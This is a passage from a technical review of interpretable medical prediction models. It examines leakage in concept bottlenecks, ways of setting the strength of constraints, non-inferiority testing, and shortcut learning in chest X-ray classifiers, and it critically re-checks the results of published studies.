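A bottleneck can also keep its accuracy through leakage, which occurs when the finding scores carry information about the diagnosis that is not part of the findings themselves. In the melanoma example, suppose a photograph shows none of the three signs. With all scores at 0.10, the predicted risk is 8%. If the network has learned that a ruler in the picture goes with cancer, it can raise all three scores to 0.45 when a ruler is present. The predicted risk is then 32%, but each score still means "probably absent", so a clinician who reads the findings as yes or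 no would not notice the change.

Joint training encourages this because it rewards any change in the scores that improves the diagnosis. Training in sequence removes that reward, but a score can still carry information beyond the finding it is named for. For example, if the network gives slightly higher scores to pictures from a cancer clinic, the final step can learn to use that difference.

Skirzyński and colleagues detect leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 and feeding the rounded scores back into the model. Rounding doesn't change any finding from present to absent, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using other information in the scores. They also tested training images in which software, instead of people, had labelled the robots' parts. The ordinary bottleneck was then 71.9% accurate, and replacing all its scores with the true values reduced this to 53.6%.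 Rounding its scores caused a similar drop, and the researchers saw the same pattern in two real datasets.

The rounding test can exaggerate leakage because it also removes legitimate uncertainty. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1, although a careful clinician would treat patients with those scores differently.

Another test measures the leaked information directly. It calculates how much a predicted finding reveals about the diagnosis, subtracts how much the true finding reveals, and divides the difference by the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. A positive result means the prediction is more informative than the true finding, which should happen only through leakage or chance. A similar calculation for pairs of findings shows whether the score for one finding carries information about another.

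The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no findings. This removes the fine differences between scores, so a model that depended on them will lose accuracy. It is less clear how much a model that did not depend on them would lose. ReCAP, which uses only yes, no and unsure, was slightly more accurate on average than the ordinary bottleneck, so the loss can be small. But ReCAP also chooses its findings differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding the scores.

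Even yes-or-no answers about findings can leak information about the diagnosis if wrong answers help the model predict it. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues built a reference method that had access to the true diagnosis when choosing which findings to use. On two of the five datasets, it relied on wrong findings more often than ReCAP did, because a wrong finding sometimes pushed the model towards the right diagnosis.

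### Findings that lose their meaning

The names can become empty without any leakage. Han and Kim's bottleneck predicts the volume of the heart's main chamber when it is full and when it has contracted, and then calculates

ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

A heart that holds 100 millilitres when full and 40 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60%, but so does one with volumes of 2 and 0.8. Training on ejection fraction alone cannot distinguish between them. The model predicted full volumes of 1.6 to 2.0 millilitres for every patient, when the true average was 92. A cardiologist could not have used these predictions to judge whether a heart was enlarged.

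They first tried to fix this by penalising errors in the ratio of the two volumes, which made no difference because an error in the ratio is the same as an error in the ejection fraction. Penalising volume errors in millilitres cut the average error in the full volume from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, but raised the error in ejection fraction by 0.4 points. Roughly tripling this penalty did not improve the volumes further. Without the penalty, the two volumes would have been useless to a clinician, though the accuracy lost by adding it did not come from a shortcut.

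### A side channel for unnamed information

Developers can compensate for an incomplete list of findings by adding a side channel, which carries extra information from the image to the final step. In the robot task with the incomplete list, one such design was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for the strict bottleneck. This closed most of the gap to the unrestricted network.

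However, the findings mattered less in this design than in the strict bottleneck, since correcting every part raised its accuracy by about two points rather than eight. Another design with a side channel reached only 74.0%. Its accuracy rose by 8 points when Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the findings, so learning an incomplete list of findings had evidently made its representation of the image worse.

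An unrestricted side channel also lets the model use every shortcut that the bottleneck was meant to exclude. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) therefore penalise use of the side channel in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*. They extend the EYE penalty, replacing the known risk factors with the named findings. The model should then use the side channel mainly for information that the findings don't provide.

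That remainder may be a real sign that nobody listed or a shortcut that no finding resembles. The penalty applies equally to both, so one strong enough to remove the shortcut also removes the real sign. Narain and colleagues raise the same objection to penalties against shortcuts in general. A developer can at least use a permutation test to measure how much the model relies on the side channel.

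### Tying findings to places in the image

A clinician can check a finding more easily if the model shows where it is. Fang and colleagues locate findings with a generator, a network that can redraw a medical image from a compact code. The model predicts the findings from the same code. For each finding, the software changes the code to make the finding stronger or weaker, redraws the image and marks the pixels that change most. It repeats this with changes of different sizes and keeps the places marked in several versions.

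Unlike a heatmap, the redrawn image also shows which visual features the model associates with the finding. If strengthening "irregular streaks" draws hairs across the lesion, a dermatologist can see the mistake. But the method depends on how well the generator redraws the original, and the generator may also change other features that usually accompany the finding.

On skin lesions, the model's average F1 score for findings was 63%, the same as the best competing model's, which had learned from locations marked by experts. Fang and colleagues judge the model's locations for these findings only from example images, although experts' markings were available for the skin lesions. They also do not compare its diagnoses with those of an unrestricted network, so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

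### A radiologist's map of causes

Most bottlenecks reason from findings to diseases. Rafferty and colleagues reverse the direction, because diseases cause findings. A radiologist filled in a grid of 11 findings and six labels, marking each pair as strongly linked, weakly linked or unlinked. A mass, for example, is strongly linked to suspected cancer and not at all to pneumonia. The probability of a finding is then

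1 − (1 − leak) × Π (1 − strength of the link)

where the product covers the diseases that the patient has, and the leak (unrelated to leakage) is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. This formula, called a noisy-OR, treats each disease as a separate chance to produce the finding.

Suppose cancer produces a visible mass with a strength of 0.7 and the leak is 0.05. A mass then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% of patients with cancer and 5% of the others. If 10% of patients have cancer, Bayes' rule gives a patient with a mass a 61% chance of having cancer. The real model does this calculation for every combination of the six labels, using the scores for all the findings.

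Training adjusts the strengths of the links but cannot create one that the radiologist ruled out in the grid. The model reached an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that was free to link anything and 0.736 for the ordinary bottleneck in the table, whose final step was a decision tree. The free version learned some strange links, including one from a collapsed lung to an unremarkable X-ray.

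The grid may have improved accuracy by giving the constrained model a better starting point, so the gain doesn't establish that medical knowledge helped. The constrained model started training from the radiologist's ratings, while the free model started with all links equal. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the gap, because the free model learned only 66 links from about 32,000 training images. Starting the free model from the same ratings would show whether the constraint itself matters. The decision tree may have a low AUC because trees give many patients the same score. All the models use one radiologist's list of findings and were trained and tested on only one collection of X-rays.

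### Adding context from clinical notes

Narain and colleagues try to fill the gaps in the list instead. Laboratory values alone often cannot distinguish ARDS from heart failure, since both lower the oxygen in the blood. The researchers had a language model read each patient's discharge summary, X-ray reports and heart ultrasound reports, and answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had pneumonia or heart failure. These answers went straight to the final step, along with the findings predicted from the measurements.

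Accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.79. But adding the same answers to an unrestricted neural network also raised its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79, so the gain came from the notes, not the bottleneck.

Some of it may also be circular, because the clinician who decided which of the 1,953 patients had ARDS read their notes and reports, and one of the eight questions was whether the notes suggest ARDS. The question about pneumonia was enough to reach 0.76 by itself, so the ARDS question was not essential. Yet when experts checked the pneumonia answers, only 56% of the patients marked "yes" had pneumonia. Those answers may be useful because they reflect something broader, such as notes that describe severe lung trouble of any kind.

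The researchers argue that the added context reduces leakage, citing in part a rise from 0.08 to 0.21 in the information shared between the predicted and true diagnoses. But that rise mostly reflects better diagnoses. The more direct measure described above gives mixed results. Averaged over the 14 original findings, excess information about the diagnosis rose slightly, from 0.012 to 0.020, while excess information about other findings fell from 0.015 to 0.010.

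Their results from correcting findings also look better than they are. They corrected findings only for patients whom the model had misdiagnosed, so any change that reversed the diagnosis counted as a success. In the model without notes, inserting the true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Inserting the average value across all patients, which contains no information about the individual patient, fixed 26 missed cases and 40 false alarms. A fair test would correct the findings of every patient and also count the diagnoses that became wrong.

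### Reasoning from guidelines

Clinical guidelines often explain how to weigh findings together, which a list of findings does not. Harmanani and colleagues use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to write a short report on each training image from its findings, its diagnosis and the guideline for breast imaging. The image network then learns to match images with their reports. When the researchers added this training to the strict bottleneck, its AUC rose from 0.918 to 0.920 on ultrasound and from 0.818 to 0.831 on mammography. The mammography result is slightly above the unrestricted network's 0.824, though the difference is too small to mean much.

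Their full system, MedCBR, does better, with 0.942 and 0.840, but it is no longer a bottleneck because it predicts the diagnosis directly from the image and predicts the findings separately. A language model then receives both predictions, together with the guideline, and writes an explanation. If a radiologist corrected a finding, the explanation might change but the predicted probability of cancer would not. Learning the findings may well have improved the image network, but nothing forces the diagnosis to depend on them.

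A good explanation is also weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A radiologist reviewed 20 cases and rated how well several systems interpreted and combined the findings according to the guideline. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model that had no training on these images, scored 99% or 100% on every rating. It detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammography. MedCBR received lower ratings for its reasoning but detected 82.5% on ultrasound and 78.7% on mammography.

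## Setting the strength of the constraint and measuring its cost

The usual way to choose the penalty strength λ for a soft constraint is to try several values:

1. Before training, agree with clinicians on how to measure reliance and how much performance they would give up for it.
2. Train models with λ = 0 and with a range of strengths, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, using several random starts for each.
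3. Measure reliance and performance on validation patients, who took no part in training, and plot one against the other.
4. Discard every setting that another setting beats on both.
5. Among the rest, choose the setting with the most reliance whose loss of performance is acceptable.
6. Compare that model with the unconstrained one, once, on test patients whose data nobody has used so far.

Suppose the critical feature is blood oxygen. The developer measures reliance as the fall in AUC after shuffling the oxygen values, and clinicians accept an AUC up to 0.010 lower than the unconstrained model's. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

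| λ | Reliance on oxygen | Validation AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.850 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.852 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.838 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.801 |

A strength of 0.1 does better than 0 on both measures, and 0.3 does better than 1. Of the four remaining settings, 3 and 10 lose more than the limit of 0.010. That leaves 0.1 and 0.3, and the developer chooses 0.3. Someone who saw the table before setting the limit might well have accepted a loss of 0.012.

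Part of the best setting's validation AUC is usually luck, so the final test needs patients who weren't used to choose the setting. The myeloma study had no such test because it compared all its penalty strengths on the same 122 patients.

The measure of reliance should also differ from the quantity the penalty acts on. If the penalty acts on a heatmap, shuffling pixels is a better check than the heatmap itself.

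### Requiring a level of reliance

The alternative is constrained optimisation, in which the developer states the required level of reliance and the software adjusts λ during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this should be the default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their main objection to a fixed λ is that it only weights the requirement against the loss, and the developer must train the model to find out what level of reliance it reaches.

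In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty strengths spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 weakest left the average at 54% or less, and the six strongest pushed it to 75% or more. The constrained method met the target with 15 of 20 step sizes and was 84% accurate, against 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. A finer search between two of the strengths might well have found one that worked, as they acknowledge, but each extra attempt requires a full training run.

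Sometimes no penalty strength works. Suppose the loss is cos x and the amount of unwanted behaviour is sin x, for x between 0 and π/2, and unwanted behaviour must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted answer is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. With a penalty, training minimises cos x + λ sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the range. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where unwanted behaviour is greatest. A developer who raised λ past 1 would see the model jump to x = 0, where there is no unwanted behaviour but the loss is 1. Neural networks can have losses of this kind, though it is unclear how often this problem affects medical classifiers.

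For a requirement on reliance, the shortfall is

g = required reliance − actual reliance

which is zero or negative when the model meets the requirement. Training alternates between two steps. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower loss + λg, and then it updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η g)

Here η is a step size. If the requirement is 0.05, reliance is 0.02 and η is 10, λ rises by 0.3. If reliance then rises to 0.06, λ falls by 0.1. When training goes well, λ settles at the value that holds reliance at 0.05, or at zero if the model meets the requirement without a penalty.

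This simple version can swing back and forth without settling, as it does in the cosine example. The augmented Lagrangian method steadies it by adding a squared term. Training minimises

loss + λ g + (μ/2) g²

and the update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + μ g)

where μ is a positive number that sets both the weight of the squared term and the size of the update. (If the model exceeds the requirement by so much that λ + μg is negative, both extra terms switch off.) With an equivalent form of damping, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer to the cosine example at every limit they tried.

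*Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that developers of deep networks at the time mostly used penalties instead of Lagrangian training. Ramirez and colleagues put the extra computation at about 2% to 5% per run in two examples, but acknowledge that the method still needs careful tuning. Training estimates g from small batches of patients, so the updates to λ are noisy. A requirement that holds on the training patients can fail on new ones, so the validation and test steps are still necessary. A λ that never stops growing often means that the model cannot meet the requirement.

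Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, and reliance on a clinical finding is often such a preference. A clinician may be sure that oxygen should matter without knowing how many points of AUC should depend on it. The developer can then make reliance the objective and loss the constraint, choosing the near-optimal model that relies most on oxygen while keeping loss within the agreed limit. This can distort the effects of other features, as the two-feature example showed.

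### Explanation constraints guided learning

Shahbazian et al. (2025), in *Joint explainable and fair AI in healthcare*, apply this kind of training to medical data under the name explanation constraints guided learning (ECGL). Their update differs from the standard one:

λ ← λ + μ × max(0, g)

Here λ can only increase, so if a noisy early stage of training drives it too high, it stays too high. The algorithm also increases μ while the violations remain large. It adjusts the constraints themselves during training, so the final model may not meet the developer's original requirement.

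Their first experiment used a standard set of 768 diabetes records. Each constraint consists of a range of one measurement and the rate of diabetes observed in the dataset for that range. For glucose above 170, for example, the rate is 0.84, and training penalizes the model if it predicts a much lower probability. If the researchers calculated these rates from all the records, as their description suggests, some information about the test patients entered the training.

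With all the constraints, accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.786. These figures are consistent with a test set of 154 patients, and if so, the constrained model classified six more patients correctly. If only one of the two models was right on 24 of the patients, the constrained model on 15 and the base model on 9, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. Seven other models, each with constraints on a single feature, also beat the base model, by one to four patients. Any constraint may help with so few records, but an unusually poor run of the base model would produce the same pattern, and Shahbazian et al. report no repeated runs.

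They also report that SHAP importance rose by 36.8% on average, and conclude that the method aligns the model with medical knowledge. The figure is the plain average of seven percentage changes:

| Feature | Base model | All constraints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.173 | 0.204 | +17.5% |
| Body mass index | 0.118 | 0.106 | −10.3% |
| Family history score | 0.048 | 0.044 | −8.8% |
| Pregnancies | 0.038 | 0.042 | +9.6% |
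| Blood pressure | 0.034 | 0.041 | +21.3% |
| Insulin | 0.025 | 0.054 | +114.8% |
| Skin thickness | 0.014 | 0.030 | +113.4% |

Most of the average increase comes from insulin and skin thickness, whose scores more than doubled from very low starting values. Without these two features, the average increase would be 5.9%. The total of the seven scores rose by only 15.5%, and body mass index, which the diabetes guideline uses, became less important.

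The rise shows that one trained network's predictions varied more with insulin and skin thickness than another's did. Because the scores are averages of absolute values, they do not show whether the effects point in the right direction. The rise also does not establish greater reliance on critical features. SHAP scores grow whenever predictions move further from the average, so a model that is simply more confident will score higher on every feature. That may explain why constraining body mass index alone roughly doubled or tripled the importance of all seven features. The constraints act on predicted probabilities, not on SHAP scores, so any change in importance is a side effect. For example, constraining blood pressure alone reduced its importance by 7.7%.

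In the second experiment, Shahbazian et al. trained two networks on 2,000 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. The constrained network had to predict the location of the disease and the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis. Both networks were 87.0% accurate, but the constrained network had an AUC of 0.847, compared with 0.888 for the other. The researchers call this difference relatively small, though a drop of 0.04 is larger than most drops reported in other studies of constraints. Training a network to draw a box around the disease also does not force it to base its diagnosis on what is inside the box, and the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye.

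### Why "no significant difference" is not "no cost"

Finding no significant difference in accuracy does not show that a constraint left accuracy unchanged, although many studies of constraints draw that conclusion. An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equally accurate and rejects this assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A small test set rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so the less data researchers collect, the more likely they are to conclude that the constraint did not reduce accuracy.

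A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the constrained model is worse by at least some margin, and the data have to rule this out. Both models diagnose the same n patients. Let b be the number whom only the unconstrained model gets right, and c the number whom only the constrained model gets right. Then

accuracy cost = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The patients on whom both models are right, or both wrong, tell us nothing about the difference. At the one-sided 5% level, the constrained model passes if

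accuracy cost + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the models disagree in correctness on 16% of patients, and clinicians have set a margin of 2 percentage points. The developer wants an 80% chance of passing if the two models are in truth equally accurate. The number of test patients is then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.16 / 0.02² ≈ 2,470

where 0.842 is the value for 80% power. With that many patients the standard error is 0.8 points, so the constrained model passes if it does no more than about 0.7 points worse in the test. With 122 patients and the same rate of disagreement, the test could not rule out a loss of almost six points even if the two models had identical accuracy.

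The number of patients needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A margin of one point would require four times as many, about 9,900. The same number would be needed if the margin stayed at two points but the true loss in accuracy were one point. If the models disagreed on only 4% of patients, about 620 would be enough. Testing both models on the same patients greatly reduces the number needed. With separate groups, the developer would need about 4,950 patients per model if each model were 80% accurate.

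Passing the test means the loss in accuracy is probably smaller than the margin, but there may still be some loss. Almost any constraint would pass with a margin of ten points, so the margin has to be based on what a missed or false diagnosis does to patients.

### A benchmark with deliberately wrong constraints

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) shows a good way to measure how much a constraint reduces predictive performance, although its data concern loans and bankruptcies. Koklev compared boosted trees with and without monotone constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries. Both versions used the same training cases, test cases and features, and were tuned over the same range of settings. To estimate the uncertainty, he drew 1,000 random resamples of the test cases and scored both models on each, so a resample full of hard cases affected both.

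He then trained models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk of default. These are the results for XGBoost, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC:

| Dataset | Test cases | Loss of AUC, correct directions (95% interval) | Loss of AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 300 | 1.1% (−1.0 to 3.2) | 2.5% |
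| Polish Bankruptcy | 3,151 | 2.3% (0.1 to 4.4) | about 3.7% |
| Taiwan Credit | 9,000 | 0.8% (0.3 to 1.3) | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 0.2% (0.1 to 0.3) | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 225,277 | 0.1% (0.1 to 0.2) | 9.7% |

Statistical significance is a poor guide to which losses matter. The loss for German Credit is the only one that is not significant, yet it could be as large as 3.2%, while the significant loss for Lending Club is too small to matter. With a margin of 2%, the constraints would pass on the three largest test sets and fail on the other two.

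Reversing the constraints tests whether the experiment could have detected a drop in performance. On German Credit, even the reversed constraints caused no significant drop, so the result for the correct constraints is only weak evidence of how they affect performance. On Give Me Some Credit, the reversed constraints reduced performance about 100 times as much as the correct ones, which is strong evidence that the features matter and that the chosen directions fit the data.

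The results on the Polish data are less reassuring, because constraints in the correct directions lowered performance more than half as much as constraints in the reversed directions. Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features and suspects this left the models too little freedom for a dataset of about 10,500 companies. Some of the directions presumed correct may also be wrong, because many of the features are overlapping financial ratios, and a ratio's effect can reverse when the others are held constant.

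His intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test cases. He split each dataset once, so the intervals don't include variation from a different split or another training run.

In medicine, the prostate cancer study comes closest because it resampled training sets and reversed directions, but it covers only one disease. In *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used monotone constraints to predict which patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract would need a transfusion. They trained on two hospitals in Chongqing, China, and tested on a third. The constrained model had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.920 for ordinary XGBoost.

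The comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the new model also limited which features could interact and gave more weight to groups of patients on whom it did badly. Li and colleagues also did not test the constraints with their directions reversed. Accuracy is an average of the success rates on patients who did and did not need a transfusion, weighted by the number in each group, so the published figures imply what share of the test patients needed one. That share is about 23% for all six comparison models but 42% for the constrained model, so at least one of the constrained model's figures must be wrong.

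### What a single score hides

Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who acts on a 40% risk might not act on a 20% risk. *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* describes a model with an AUC of 0.94 that systematically overestimated the chance that a patient would need a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. After the researchers recalibrated the model, its highest predicted probability was about 31%.

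A constraint can also make predicted probabilities less accurate. On the Polish bankruptcy data, AUC fell by 2.0% to 2.9% depending on the library, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by about 13%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare bankruptcies, fell by 14% to 16%. A developer should therefore plot predicted against observed risk for both models, and recalibrate both on validation patients before comparing them.

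Two models with nearly the same AUC can also make very different mistakes at the threshold where doctors act. In the transfusion study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.854 and a neural network 0.849. At a threshold of 50%, logistic regression identified 58.5% of the patients who needed blood, and the network identified 85.4%. But the network also raised false alarms for 36% of the other patients, compared with 7% for logistic regression. Much of the gap might disappear with a different threshold for each model, so a fair comparison measures how many sick patients each model finds at the same false-alarm rate.

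Results also vary between training runs. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.844 for a model that averaged five random starts, and 0.848 when the researchers repeated the procedure. In the transfusion study, five versions of XGBoost trained on overlapping sets of patients had AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.020. If a developer trains the constrained and unconstrained models only once each, a difference of 0.01 between their AUCs could easily come from the random start or the choice of training patients. A non-inferiority test doesn't solve this, because it compares two particular trained models. To estimate how much the constraint itself lowers the AUC, the developer has to train both versions many times and average the differences.

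Overall accuracy hides errors on rare findings, so the classifier needs a separate test on patients with the critical feature. If 2% of patients have the feature, finding the 2,470 or so needed for the same non-inferiority test would take about 124,000 patients in all. Few hospitals have that many, so the developer will usually have to report the raw counts of missed and false diagnoses in this group and accept a wide margin of error.

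Even a measure designed for subgroups can mislead on its own. When Shahbazian et al. added the constraints to their pneumonia networks, the ratio between the error rates for men and women moved closer to equality, from 0.51 to 0.65. They describe this in the abstract as a 13% improvement in fairness. But the difference between the two error rates, which they leave out of the abstract, grew from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

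## Accuracy at other hospitals

Developers usually measure how much accuracy a constraint removes by testing the model on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Shortcuts work as well on those patients as they did in training, so the constrained model seems less accurate than the unconstrained one. The unconstrained model would lose that advantage at another hospital.

Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and clinical signs give the correct diagnosis in 80% of patients at every hospital. At the home hospital, the presence or absence of a mark that one scanner leaves on its images matches the correct diagnosis in 90% of patients, because staff send most sick patients to that scanner. At other hospitals it matches in 50%, no better than chance. If the mark and the signs err independently, they disagree in 26 of every 100 home patients, and the mark is right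 in 18 of those 26. The most accurate model for the home hospital therefore follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so its diagnosis never depends on the signs.

| | Home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the unconstrained model, which follows the mark | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the constrained model, which uses only the signs | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy cost of the constraint | 10 points | −30 points |

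A non-inferiority test at the home hospital with a two-point margin would reject the constrained model, even though that model is far more accurate at other hospitals. The constrained and unconstrained models are equally accurate at a hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of patients. If both kinds of hospital in the table use the same model, the constraint raises overall accuracy when more than a quarter of the patients come from hospitals other than the home hospital.

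### Hospital signals in pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave an early real example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A classifier trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

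The network could have achieved much of its 0.931 AUC by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average almost three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so blacking out the corners would not have removed the signal.

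Knowing which hospital a patient came from doesn't help a network rank patients within that hospital, and the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. A developer with data from several hospitals can therefore detect this kind of shortcut by computing the AUC separately for each hospital, without an external test.

Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A model used only at Mount Sinai could still fail when a department replaces its scanner.

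To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Home AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
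| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the data works like a constraint, because the hospital no longer predicts the disease. Compared with the most unbalanced set in the first row, balancing lowered the home AUC by 0.160 and raised the Indiana AUC by 0.091. The home figure is rough because each network was apparently tested on different home patients, with the same imbalance as its training data. The Indiana figure is rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the unbalanced network and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one). The balanced network did better in Indiana than all four others, but these comparisons aren't independent because they share the same 39 cases.

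Comparing models on the same outside patients is more useful than comparing how much each model's performance drops away from its home hospital, because a model with a large drop can still be the better choice. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data dropped by 0.116 but still scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on only one of the two hospitals scored 0.756 and 0.725 there.

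### COVID-19 detectors

The early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

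The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But networks trained on those data also did badly on the other dataset, as did simpler models. Another possible explanation was that many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. The researchers tested this by counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but accuracy still dropped on the other dataset.

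DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence by altering the images. They swapped the left and right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. Each prediction shifted towards the class its new marker came from, and it shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

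### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on both datasets. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a network that recognises men gains accuracy in both. They conclude that signs of disease account for less than half of their networks' performance, since half was lost at the new hospital and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts like these. This is only a rough estimate, because a network may use both a shortcut and a real sign of disease when either would have been enough.

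Signs of treatment are just as widespread. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lung did worse on two large public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, an ordinary external test would not expose the problem. But the patients who most need the diagnosis have not been treated yet, and Zech and colleagues warn that an emergency department using such a model could miss them. The developer should therefore also report accuracy on X-rays without drains, both at the original hospital and at others.

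### Attempts to remove shortcuts

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately created shortcuts for networks diagnosing heart failure, using 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected training patients so that one attribute, such as being female or over 63, matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested the networks on 111 patients for whom the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated.

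Their remedy has two stages. The network first learns to detect pneumonia from data in which the attribute does not predict the label. The developer then freezes everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and retrains that layer to diagnose heart failure. This is a hard constraint, since the last layer can only recombine visual patterns that the network has already learned. All the networks started from one trained on everyday photographs, and three of the four versions also trained on two large public collections of chest X-rays:

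| Attribute that matched heart failure in training | Ordinary training | Public X-rays first, all layers retrained | Public X-rays first, last layer retrained | Public X-rays, then pneumonia, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Female sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Black race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
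| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full method had the highest AUC in four rows and tied in the fifth, but most of the gain came from the public X-rays and the frozen layers. The pneumonia stage added between 0 and 0.06 to the AUC, which is too little to measure reliably with 111 patients.

The method also left much of the shortcut in place. After training on the data skewed by sex, the corrected network's predicted risk of heart failure separated women from men with an AUC of 0.84. The ordinary network scored 0.92, and a network that ignored sex would have scored about 0.5. The corrected network's predictions were worse at separating patients with heart failure from those without it, with an AUC of 0.73.

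Jabbour and colleagues do not report how the networks performed on patients with the same skew as the training data, so the loss of accuracy on such patients is unknown. It may have been substantial, because sex perfectly predicted the diagnosis under that skew, and a network trained to identify sex did so with an AUC of 0.96.

In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the training images with one filter for patients with heart failure and a slightly different one for everyone else. Because the training patients stayed the same, they could compare the remedy with training on images in which the filter carried no information about heart failure. That training gave an AUC of 0.82. The remedy also reached 0.82 when the difference between the filters was hard to detect, but only 0.69 when it was easy to detect. Ordinary training reached 0.62 and 0.53, respectively. The benefit mostly vanished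 if the filter also strongly predicted pneumonia in the first stage.

Another approach is to teach the network where the abnormality is. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper et al., 2022) examines whether this makes networks rely less on features that predict the label but do not generalise, starting with a theoretical analysis. The idea is plausible because a scanner mark can predict that a lesion is present but doesn't help to outline it. The mark could still help a network decide whether to outline anything, so location labels reduce the advantage of using it but don't eliminate it.

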